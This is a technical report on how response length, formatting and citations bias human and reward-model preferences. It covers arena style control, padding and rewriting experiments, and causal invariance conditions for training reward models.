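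Arenas rank language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model with one strength, β, for each language model instead of a reward for each response. In 2024, LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, added the differences in style between the two responses. The formula in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) amounts to

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

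where Δ is the difference in a style feature and γ its weight. For length, LMSYS divided the difference between the two token counts by their sum and then standardised the result. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, which means 28% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient rose from 0.031 to 0.111 for lists and from 0.019 to 0.056 for bold text. Much of the apparent influence of formatting therefore overlapped with the influence of length. Adjusting for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

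The model strengths account for whatever is constant about each language model, including its average knowledge. This closes the path style ← generating model → content → label. The path style ← content → label stays open, because the same model's responses are longer when they have more content to cover. LMSYS gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that could both improve and lengthen an answer, and has announced plans for randomised trials.

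Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the formula to emojis and emotional tone, still without randomisation. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks the second result is probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. If so, the right tone depends on the prompt, which a single coefficient for tone would hide.

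### Bold text and length on compar:IA

*What Wins a Vote?* applies this kind of regression to 137,293 French-language votes on compar:IA. The researchers reconstructed the text each user had seen at the time of voting and measured its formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. They measured vocabulary variety as the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 tokens, which makes it almost independent of response length.

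The table shows how the odds of winning change with one extra standard deviation of each feature. Every column controls for which models generated the responses, and asterisks mark estimates that are not clearly different from zero.

| Feature | Each formatting feature alone | All formatting features together | Length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
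| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7%* |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%* | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 votes that have every measurement. On those votes, the figure for bold text is 20.4% with formatting features alone, so the smaller sample does not explain the fall to 11.0%. For two otherwise equal responses, 11.0% higher odds correspond to a win rate of 52.6%, and 8.3% higher odds to 52.0%.

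Long answers tend to contain more bold text, headings and lists, so the regression's estimate for each feature depends on which others are included. Leaving out the model strengths raises the last column's figure for bold text from 11.0% to 29.1%. Much of the raw association therefore comes from differences between models, since some models format heavily and also win often.

The estimates for bold text are +38.9% for advice, +34.7% for summaries, +15.1% for writing and −11.8% for translation, although the interval for translation includes zero. The pooled association for code blocks is close to zero, which obscures estimates of +13.1% for programming and −6.1% for writing. These differences between tasks are only suggestive, because the researchers sorted prompts into tasks using untested keyword rules that left about a third of the prompts unclassified.

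Length matters less when answers are already long. One standard deviation of extra length goes with 44.6% higher odds of being chosen among answers below the median length of 691 tokens, and 6.3% higher odds among those above it. A single coefficient for length therefore mostly averages over lengths at which more words make little difference.

Bold text's association with winning also weakens in longer conversations, falling in the full regression from +15.8% after one user message to +3.1% after several, while the figures for length and vocabulary variety change much less. The researchers suggest that bold text and headings help people find the important points when they have little other evidence about the models, and matter less once people have watched the models handle corrections. But users decide whether to continue partly in reaction to the responses they have read, so content and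 style both affect conversation length. Comparing short conversations with long ones can therefore create differences that bold text did not cause.

### Whether style control makes a ranking better

On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the ranking with style control more believable. In the research data, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

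*What Wins a Vote?* tests whether such changes bring the ranking closer to capability by comparing it with seven benchmarks that do not use arena votes. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and covers 38 of the models. Its rank correlation is 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjustment for formatting, and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment lowers the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks, but every interval for the change includes zero. The benchmarks also share many models, so the seven results are not independent evidence.

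There is therefore no evidence that the adjusted ranking tracks capability better. The comparison also leaves out the most striking changes, because neither GPT-5.3 nor that version of Mistral Medium has a matching score on the index. An arena is supposed to measure preference, so a lower correlation with capability would not necessarily be a fault.

Style control can remove quality along with length. Suppose model A's answers average 200 words more than model B's. For both models, every extra 100 words adds 0.3 points of reward because the words contain useful information, and raters do not care about length itself. At equal length, A is 0.4 points better, so its average lead is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 points, which gives it a win rate of 73%. Style control estimates a weight of 0.3 per 100 words and removes the 0.6 points that raters awarded for information, which leaves A with a lead of 0.4 points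 and a win rate of 60%.

If raters instead liked length itself at the same rate, the votes would look identical, and removing the 0.6 points would be exactly the correction intended for the arena. Content affects word count, so holding word count fixed also partly holds content fixed. For a similar reason, *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) does not adjust its main results for length. Its explanations that describe a benefit are longer because of that description.

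*What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This seems sensible because readers can see how much a model's position depends on measured style, and neither ranking is presented as the correct one.

### Citations in scientific answers

A citation can be part of both the content and the style of an answer, because it tells the reader where a claim comes from and also makes the answer look scholarly. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed human choices between scientific answers in two datasets. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, measured by entropy. Four citations have a diversity of 2 bits if each is to a different source, and 0 if all are to the same one.

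The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, for one extra standard deviation of each feature with the others held constant.

| Feature | SciArena (12,249 pairs) | ResearchQA (169 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatches between text and reference list | – | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

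In both datasets, people favoured answers that drew on more varied sources but contained fewer citations. A simple count would not show this pattern, because an answer with more sources usually has more citations. The penalty for mismatched references is reassuring, as a missing entry may mean that the model invented the source.

The two estimates for length are very different. SciArena covers 23 language models, and the regression allows for differences between them. All the ResearchQA pairs compare the same two models, and the regression does not include which model wrote which answer. If one model wrote longer answers and was also better in ways that the other features don't measure, the estimate for length would include part of that advantage. The small sample and different annotators may also contribute to the difference.

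Hou and colleagues emphasise that their results are correlations. They also ran an experiment, but only with AI judges, in which they shuffled the words in citation titles or changed publication years and left the answers unchanged. The judges became less likely to prefer an answer after its citations were altered. It is unknown whether people would react the same way, especially since the human annotators could open the sources.

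### Regenerating the weaker document

The length reversal in *JudgmentBench* comes closest to an experiment on the total effect of length. When Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker legal document in each pair to make it the longer one, they chose the new length by reflecting the old word count around the excellent document's:

$$T = 2w_{\text{excellent}} - w_{\text{weaker}}$$

If the excellent document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target was 1,800. The researchers kept the first complete draft that came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent document. If a draft failed, they adjusted the requested word count and tried again.

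In the decomposition described earlier, *L* is the advantage from being longer and *Q* is what remains, both in percentage points.

| Excellent document against | Judgments | Win rate before | Win rate after | *L* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an intermediate one | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| a good one | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 13.3 | 7.0 |

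The 95% interval for the overall *Q* runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the lawyers may have seen almost no difference in quality apart from length.

The decomposition assumes that being 400 words longer helps a document as much as being 400 words shorter hurts it. If extra length matters less as documents grow, as the compar:IA votes suggest, that assumption is wrong. Suppose the excellent document gained 16 points from being longer than the original weaker document, and lost only 10 from being shorter than the regenerated one. The formula would then give their average, 13, as *L* and add half their difference, 3 points, to *Q*, making *Q* 7 when its true value is 4.

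Regeneration also changes more than length, because the model writes a new document with different arguments and perhaps different mistakes. Given a higher word target, the model may add analysis or repeat itself, and choosing among drafts by length could favour drafts that do either. *L* is therefore closer to a total effect than to a direct one, and the other changes could have raised or lowered it. All 300 new judgments concerned regenerated pairs, so any change in the lawyers' standards between the two rounds would also affect *L*.

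In the original judgments, the lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in length and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest, where one document was at least 962 words longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded to which document was longer rather than to how much longer it was. If so, a regression that gives every extra word the same weight would describe their choices poorly.

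### Padding peer reviews

The cleanest experiment on the direct effect of length used reviews of scientific papers rather than language model responses. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, and lengthened them by hand from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated headings and summaries, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers, trying to add nothing useful.

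Each of 458 evaluators, none of whom had seen the reviews before, scored one review in either its original or its padded version, assigned at random. The random assignment kept the evaluators' tastes and the quality of the reviews from confounding the comparison. Padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. If we pair each evaluator of a padded review with each evaluator of its original, the padded version has the higher score about 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

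The evaluators also rated four separate qualities on a five-point scale. Padding raised the coverage rating by 0.83 points, the largest increase of the four, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. People apparently took length as a sign that a review was thorough. Padding raised the overall score by 0.39 points even among the conference's meta-reviewers, experienced evaluators who oversee other reviewers.

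Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators never saw the two versions side by side. A rater who compares a padded answer with its original can see that the extra words only repeat the original, so the effect could be smaller or negative in preference data.

### The missing experiment on formatting

There is less evidence on the direct effect of formatting. In September 2026, *What Wins a Vote?* still listed an experiment that varies formatting while keeping content fixed as a next step. Related experiments measure other things. For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a chatbot rewrote neutral answers in a warm style with emojis, but the researchers studied whether people relied on the answers or checked them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an explanation made people rate an answer more highly whether or not it was correct, but an explanation adds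 content and doesn't just change the formatting.

An arena could run the missing experiment on bold text by removing it from one of the two responses, chosen at random. If bold text had no effect, the response that kept it would win half of the decisive votes, however much the two responses differed in quality. About 2,900 votes, roughly 2% of those in the compar:IA dataset, would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52.6%, the figure implied by the full regression for compar:IA. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared votes on identical stored answers that appeared either all at once or gradually, so it is practical to vary the display while keeping the text fixed.

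### Why one rewrite is not enough

Padding responses by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to rewrite them with more or less of an attribute. However, the model also changes other things. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with film reviews and an attribute that should not matter, whether the review begins with a vowel.

They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model scored one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these scores suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked. When it rewrote its own version to begin with a vowel again, the result also had no typos and scored −5.6. The two rewrites differ only in the opening, so comparing them gives an estimated effect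 of zero.

The general argument takes one line of algebra. Let *a* be the reward for the attribute, *b* the reward for everything else in the original, and *s* the reward for the side changes that rewriting introduces. If the original has the attribute, then

$$\text{original} - \text{rewrite} = (a+b) - (b+s) = a - s$$

$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{rewrite} = (a+b+s) - (b+s) = a$$

In the example, *a* is 0 and *s* is 2. For an original without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the order of subtraction is reversed. Reber and colleagues average over originals with and without the attribute.

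The side changes cancel under two assumptions. The changes must follow the same pattern in both rewrite directions, and their contribution to the reward must not depend on the attribute. Typo corrections fit the first assumption well, because GPT-4o almost always fixes typos. But if the model polished the text a little more with each pass, the second rewrite would have an advantage unrelated to the attribute.

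Length is a harder case because a model may add details when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they do not cancel, and the estimate falls somewhere between the direct and total effects of length.

Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length when they rewrote responses twice than when they compared the scores of long and short responses. They suggest that the length bias attributed to some reward models may largely be an artefact of the simpler comparison. Their method measures how reward models score text, not what people prefer. A reward model whose scores are unaffected by padding could have been trained on labels from raters who like padding.

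Single rewrites cause the same problem with human raters. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people tended to find scientific text clearer and more exciting after a language model had improved it. Raters could therefore prefer a rewrite meant only to add headings because the model also polished the wording.

### When people judge the rewrites

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to create pairs of answers for both people and reward models. The attributes they studied included length, jargon and structure (such as the use of lists). For each attribute, they took 100 questions, had GPT-4o write and rewrite the answers, and collected three judgments of every pair.

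| Attribute | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models scored that version higher |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Structure | about as often as the reward models | 89.5% |

The figure for people's choices about length comes from 89 pairs with a clear majority, which gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 44%. People therefore disliked the longer versions, while the reward models tended to favour them. Across all the attributes in the study, having more of an attribute correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and at 0.36 with the reward models' choices.

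The result for jargon shows that an association can differ greatly from an effect. Responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it in a sample of the reward models' training data, but only 20.9% of the time in the rewritten pairs. One possible explanation is that jargon accompanied better answers in the training data, and that people disliked it when the rest of the answer was the same. The prompts and raters also differed, and GPT-4o may have added more jargon than most answers contain. Structured responses, by contrast, won 65.5% of the time in the training data and considerably more often after rewriting, perhaps because the difference was easier to notice when little else varied.

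The longer rewrites probably differed in more than length. The instruction was to make the response longer and "change *nothing* else", which is close to impossible. In one sample pair, the short version says that exercise strengthens muscles, while the long one refers to "muscular fortification through resistance training" and adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. Some raters may have disliked the inflated wording or liked the extra detail. The instruction printed for removing structure is about removing agreeable language, apparently because of a copying error, so readers cannot check exactly how the structured pairs differed.

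These people chose the shorter text, whereas padding helped the peer reviews. This may be because one group compared two versions and the other scored one, although Tripathi and colleagues found that wordier and more assertive rewrites influenced AI judges more when they compared responses than when they scored them individually. The questions could also matter, since Bharadwaj and colleagues used single-sentence questions for the length test, and many of these may need only a short answer. They also told participants to pay close attention and explain every choice in detail, which would make them less likely to use length as a shortcut.

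Some AI judges, like the reward models, favour longer responses. In the padding test in *Judging the Judges*, three of the judges favoured responses expanded mostly with filler. They could still recognise missing content, as they picked the complete response over a truncated one in 88–100% of pairs.

### Where the methods agree

Converting the results to win rates makes them easier to compare, although the versions differ by very different amounts.

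| Evidence | Closest target | Version with more of the attribute wins |
|---|---|---|
| Length on compar:IA, per standard deviation | Association | 52.0% |
| Length of legal documents, at equal quality | Total effect | 63.3% |
| Padding in peer reviews, scored separately | Direct effect | 64% |
| Longer rewrites of chatbot answers | Direct effect, imperfectly isolated | 33.7% |
| Bold text on compar:IA, per standard deviation | Association | 52.6% |
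| Structured rewrites of chatbot answers | Direct effect, imperfectly isolated | close to 90% |

People tend to prefer visibly structured responses, both in ordinary votes and when researchers try to hold the content fixed. The size of this preference is uncertain because the estimates measure different changes, and a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text is a much smaller change than a new layout. The preference may not hold for translation and other tasks where formatting has little use.

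All the methods indicate that the association between length and preference in a dataset is a poor guide to the direct effect of length. The association shrinks when analysts account for which model wrote the response, and it varies with the task, how long the response already is and the other features in the regression. Longer texts can be preferred when the extra words leave room for useful content. Empty words helped when evaluators saw one text at a time and probably hurt when careful raters saw both versions, so a developer cannot assume even the direction of the effect. Testing it in the project's own interface can be quick, since about 100 padded pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the peer-review trial.

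## Whether text causes the label or the label causes the text

Padded pairs can show whether a reward model gives higher scores for empty words, just as they can for raters. But often a developer has only texts and their labels. Veitch and colleagues worked out what pattern a model's output must show in such data if the model ignores an attribute. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

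### Counterfactual invariance

Let *X* be a text, *Y* its label and *Z* an attribute such as length. *X(z)* is the text as it would have been if somebody had set the attribute to *z* and left everything else alone. A model *f* that predicts the label from the text is counterfactually invariant to the attribute if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

with exceptions only of probability zero. If padding is the way to change length, an invariant reward model gives every response the same score as its padded copy. The definition doesn't mention the label, so a reward model can be invariant to length even if raters love long answers. It will then predict their choices less well.

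Nobody can list every feature of a text, so Veitch and colleagues divide it into three parts by causal relations alone. The first part is not affected by the attribute. The second is affected by the attribute and also causes the label or is caused by it. The third is affected by the attribute but has no causal connection with the label. An invariant model, whose predictions do not change when the attribute changes, can use only the first part.

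Whether a worked example belongs to the untouched part or the shared part of a response depends on how someone changes the length. Padding a finished answer doesn't change the example, so it belongs to the untouched part. If the writer is given more room instead, they may include the example because of that room, which puts it in the shared part. A reward model that is invariant to how much room the writer had therefore has to ignore content that raters want, while one that is invariant to padding does not.

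### The condition for each causal structure

An ordinary dataset never contains both *X(z)* and *X(z′)*, so it can't be used to check invariance directly. But the causal graph determines how the part of the text that the attribute doesn't affect relates to the attribute, and an invariant model's output must relate to the attribute in the same way. Veitch and colleagues prove what this implies for three causal structures. In each, the attribute and the label may correlate for a reason outside the text, either a confounder or selection.

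In anticausal data, the label comes first and causes the text. A film critic has an opinion, which is the label, and writes a review to express it. The film's genre is the attribute. Here an invariant model satisfies

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

which means that its output is independent of the attribute among texts with the same label. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror, and a website may list only films with many reviews. Both links connect genre to the untouched part of the review through the rating, so holding the rating fixed closes them. The remaining path, genre → shared part ← rating → untouched part, is closed at a collider. The result holds with confounding, selection or both.

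In causal data, the text comes first and somebody labels it. If there is confounding but no selection, an invariant model satisfies

$$f(X) \perp Z$$

so its output is independent of the attribute outright. Every path from the attribute to the untouched part now runs into the label from both sides, as in attribute ← confounder → label ← untouched part. The label is a collider, and the paths stay closed as long as nobody holds it fixed. Comparing only texts with the same label would open them.

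If causal data have selection but no confounding, the path attribute → selection ← label ← untouched part is open, because the dataset contains only selected texts. Suppose a project keeps a response if it is long or if users approved it. Every short response in the dataset was then approved, so the short responses tend to be better than the long ones. Holding the label fixed closes this path, and the condition is again independence given the label.

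However, holding the label fixed opens the path attribute → shared part → label ← untouched part. Veitch and colleagues therefore also require the association to be purely spurious, meaning that, given the untouched part and the attribute, the rest of the text provides no further information about the label. There must also be no confounder, because holding the label fixed would open its path too.

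### Why the conditions conflict

Suppose somebody asks a model for 50 good responses and 50 bad ones, and the label records which is which. Long responses make up 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 10 |
| Bad | 10 | 40 |
| Average of a perfect quality score | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A perfect quality score gives 1 to every good response and 0 to every bad one. Long and short responses of the same quality get the same score, so the score meets the condition for anticausal data. But it is far from unconditionally independent of length, since it averages 0.8 on long responses and 0.2 on short ones.

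Forcing outright independence on this model would discard real information about quality. A yes-or-no score that approves equal shares of long and short responses can be right about at most 70 of the 100, for example by rejecting 15 good long responses and approving 15 bad short ones. That score treats equally good responses differently because of their length, which is what the developer wanted to prevent.

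No useful score can meet both conditions here. If good responses average *a* and bad ones average *b* regardless of length, then long responses average 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* and short ones average 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*. The two averages are equal only if *a* = *b*, in which case the average score doesn't differ between good and bad responses.

The opposite mistake is possible in data where the text causes the label. Suppose users give single answers a thumbs up or down. Half the answers are good and half are long, and quality is unrelated to length. Patient users ask open questions, which get long answers, and they approve 90% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. Hurried users get short answers and approve 50% of good ones and 10% of bad ones. A perfect quality score, 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, averages 0.5 for both long and short answers. Among approved answers, however, it averages 0.64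 for long ones and 0.83 for short ones. A developer who required these two averages to be equal would make a correct model less accurate.

### Which kind of data preference labels are

When somebody produces the label from the text or the text from the label, whichever existed first is usually the cause. This rule, from *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), settles most cases. In ordinary rating, the responses exist before anyone compares them, so the data are causal, meaning that the text causes the label. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes such data with the prompt as the context, the pair of responses as the treatment and the choice as the outcome.

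The causal direction depends on the label, so the same text can have labels of both kinds. The writer of an Amazon review had a star rating in mind, and readers added helpfulness votes later, so predicting the rating from the text is anticausal and predicting the votes is causal. The legal documents in *JudgmentBench* also have both kinds of label. The instruction to write an excellent or an intermediate document came before the text, and the lawyers' choices came after it.

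Some preference datasets contain only anticausal labels. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to respond to each prompt twice, once with a response worth 10 out of 10 and once with a lower-scoring one. The first response becomes the chosen one and the second the rejected one, without anyone judging either. The lower score is 3 in the first round of training, 5 in the second and 9 in the third, which makes the pairs progressively harder to tell apart.

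Xu and colleagues avoided having a model judge responses because small models are poor judges. Mistral-7B gave 4 out of 5 to roughly 80% of the responses it scored, which covered about 60,000 prompts. Xu and colleagues' proof that the chosen response is better assumes that the scores a model associates with a text centre on its true quality. If the model instead associates a 10 with headings and enthusiasm, the label causes those features in the text too.

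An instruction can also produce the opposite of what its designer expects. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) generated some responses with an instruction to be extremely detailed and others with a plain instruction, and provisionally labelled the detailed ones as positive. When an AI judge compared the smaller model's responses, it preferred the plain response on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on 19.9%. The paper instead formed its final pairs from measured scores, so the text determined the labels.

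Another way to fix the label in advance is to let a large model write every chosen response and a small one every rejected response. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), this rule agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 80.5% of the time. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what else the label then predicts. If the large model has a style feature in a share *p* of its responses and the small one in a share *q*, the feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

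$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p - q|$$

For example, if the large model uses headings 70% of the time and the small one 30%, headings predict the label 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. For length, Curci and colleagues found large differences between model families:

| Source of the pairs | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|
| Many models, with an AI judge | 55% |
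| Qwen3 4B over Qwen3 0.6B | 82% |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 48% |

The OLMo pairs have no length shortcut, but they have others. On grade-school mathematics problems, a simple classifier based only on formatting, excluding length, ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models. For another pair, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, it did so 100% of the time.

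Training on the judged data raised one small model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while training on data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Curci and colleagues attribute the difference to the style shortcuts, though the judge may have helped in other ways. When they generated data with nine models, still without a judge, the average score improved for three of the four models they trained.

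In these datasets the label determines who writes the response and so partly determines its length. That alone does not make length and the untouched part dependent given the label, because fixing the label closes the path length ← label → untouched part. But when nine models generate the responses, fixing the label may not be enough, because some of the models that write chosen responses may be both wordier and better than others. An analyst then has to hold the generating model fixed as well.

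*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a dataset that mixes the two directions. In some pairs, the response from Qwen3 32B is automatically the winner over the one from Qwen3 0.6B, while GPT-4.1 judged other pairs. The developers also limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn subsets. A single condition for the whole dataset would be wrong for some pairs unless both kinds of pair happened to require the same one. Jin and colleagues note that researchers often combine datasets without regard to direction. A column that records how each pair was labeled would be enough to treat the two kinds separately.

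### When the label compares two texts

The theorem concerns one text and one label, but a preference label depends on two texts. The natural way to adapt it is to treat the pair of responses as the text, which response is longer as the attribute, and the difference between their rewards as the model's output.

The rewards of single responses are unsuitable for testing the conditions, because the labels don't determine the constant that a reward model adds to every response to a prompt. A higher constant for how-to questions, which get long answers, would make rewards correlate with length without changing which response to a prompt scores higher. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless applies the conditions to single responses, either all together or separately for chosen and rejected ones.

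For pairs in random order, unconditional independence implies that the reward model scores the longer response higher in half of the pairs, excluding ties. For such pairs, independence given the label implies that the winner's score minus the loser's has the same distribution whether the winner is the longer or the shorter response.

An example with selection shows the difference. Suppose a project has 1,000 pairs of responses, and the better response is the longer one in half of them. Raters choose the better response 80% of the time and ignore length. The project then keeps every pair in which the raters chose the longer response and a random half of the pairs in which they chose the shorter one.

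| The winner is | Pairs before | Pairs kept | The better response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| longer | 500 | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| shorter | 500 | 250 | 200 (80%) |

A perfect quality score agrees with the label in 80% of the kept pairs, whichever response is longer, so it meets the condition given the label. But it favours the longer response in 450 of the 750 pairs, or 60%. A developer who required it to favour the longer response in exactly half the pairs would push the model towards short answers because of a filter.

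Comparing two texts also removes some confounding. In the thumbs-up example, the users' patience would raise both rewards equally and cancel out. If the order is random, no trait of the prompt or the rater can determine whether the first response is longer. These traits can still confound a comparison that holds content fixed, for example when the analyst pools factual and creative prompts. Otherwise, a confounder has to affect the two responses differently. A visible model name could do this if one company's models write longer responses and raters prefer that company.

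### Data that fit none of the cases

If a project shows labelers the model names and also drops response pairs based on the vote and the difference in length, its data have both confounding and selection. The path through selection is open unless the label is held fixed, but holding it fixed opens the path through the confounder. An invariant reward model therefore need not meet either independence condition, and none of Veitch and colleagues' cases covers causal data with both confounding and selection.

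A more common problem is that content and length share causes. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because they assume that the part of the text that the attribute doesn't affect is linked to the attribute only through the label. In the base graph, the prompt and the generating model affect both content and style, and content also affects style directly.

In the report's first invented example, raters compared 1,000 pairs of responses and cared only about accuracy. A reward model that scores only accuracy is invariant to padding, but its preference is not independent of length. It favours the longer response in 80% of the pairs, because the more accurate response is usually longer. Even given the label, its preference depends on length. Among pairs that the first response won, the model favours that response 94% of the time if it is longer and only 50% of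 the time if it is shorter.

The model does meet a condition that Anthis and Veitch (2023) add in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*:

$$Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$$

Statisticians call this calibration. Among pairs in which the model favours the first response, that response wins 80% of the time whether it is longer or shorter. Anthis and Veitch derive the condition for data selected by the text and the attribute, which agrees with the earlier finding that such filters do not change choice probabilities. The condition also fits this example, because accuracy lies on the only path between length and label.

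The test of the three conditions used census records of people's incomes, with an invented group membership and three kinds of bias added. In the table, a zero means that a predictor built to be invariant to the group meets the condition.

| Source of the bias | Outright independence | Independence given the label | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group affects errors in the label | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
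| Selection by label and group | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection by predictors and group | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The three kinds of bias have mutually exclusive conditions. A preference for length for its own sake resembles the case in the first row, because length distorts the label without changing the content.

Calibration isn't a safe default. A reward model that gives every response the same score is invariant, but in the example with 1,000 pairs, the longer response wins 68% of the time among pairs with equal scores. Calibration works only if the model captures everything in the untouched part that connects length with the label.

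Under the more general rule in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023), an invariant score is independent of the attribute once an analyst controls for any set of variables sufficient for estimating the attribute's effect on the score. If we ignore selection, the prompt and the content are such a set in the base graph, but preference datasets don't record content separately.

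### Meeting the condition without being invariant

A reward model must meet the right condition to be invariant to the attribute, but it may meet that condition and still depend on the attribute. Suppose half the prompts are how-to questions and half are factual lookups, and a reward model always scores the longer response higher on how-to questions and the shorter one higher on lookups. It favours the longer response in half of all pairs, so its choices show no overall association with length. But swapping the lengths of the two responses in any pair would reverse its choice.

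Checking each type of prompt separately would reveal the problem with this model, but the same cancellation could occur across a feature that nobody recorded. Veitch and colleagues explain that this can happen because invariance concerns every individual text, while the conditions concern only distributions. They also warn that the training data may lack some values of the attribute, or that the graph may omit a common cause of attribute and text.

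Fawkes and Evans prove that, for a yes-or-no output, no set of independence conditions guarantees any minimum share of texts on which the output would stay the same after a change in the attribute. They also show that in almost all models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects all of them, the function must be constant. A request for a shorter answer may change nearly every sentence, so exact invariance to such requests could leave a reward model with very little to score. Invariance to padding is a more modest goal, and a developer can test it directly by making padded copies of responses.

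### Experiments with matching and mismatched conditions

Veitch and colleagues tested whether enforcing the conditions helps in practice. They trained BERT, an older language model, to classify texts and added a penalty for violating either unconditional independence or independence given the label.

One experiment used clothing reviews in which meaningless suffixes, attached to common words such as "the", correlated with the star rating. The data are anticausal, meaning that the label causes the text, so the matching condition is that predictions are independent of the suffix given the label. When training penalized violations of this condition, swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With a penalty that enforced independence without conditioning on the label, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty also reduced accuracy.

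They then used the sentiment of real reviews as the attribute and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both causal and anticausal data, while the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive in the anticausal data.

In another dataset, MNLI, annotators wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, such as "contradiction". Many used words like "not" for contradictions, and models learn this shortcut. Making a model's predictions independent of negation given the label greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. Making them independent of negation without conditioning on the label brought no improvement.

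These results support the claim that the causal direction between text and label matters. But they come from classifiers of single texts, and swapping an adjective is a much simpler change than rewriting a long answer.

### What invariance promises on new data

A developer usually wants invariance because the correlation between style and label may differ after training. Veitch and colleagues consider new data with the same causal graph and the same overall frequency of each label, but a different mix of confounders or a different selection rule. If the responses in each preference pair are randomly ordered, the label frequencies stay the same, since the first response wins half the time apart from order effects.

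Under these assumptions, the invariant model with the lowest expected loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant model on the new data. For anticausal data, this result requires no further assumptions. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) also connects independence given the label with stable performance, and tests the idea on detecting pneumonia in X-rays from men and women.

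For causal data, the association must also be purely spurious. If there is confounding, the effects of the untouched part and the confounder must be additive. Otherwise the confounder can change how much content affects the label, as when accuracy decides factual comparisons but not creative ones, and the old relationship between content and label no longer holds. Preference labels fit this additive assumption poorly even without this problem, because effects in a Bradley-Terry model add in log-odds rather than in probabilities.

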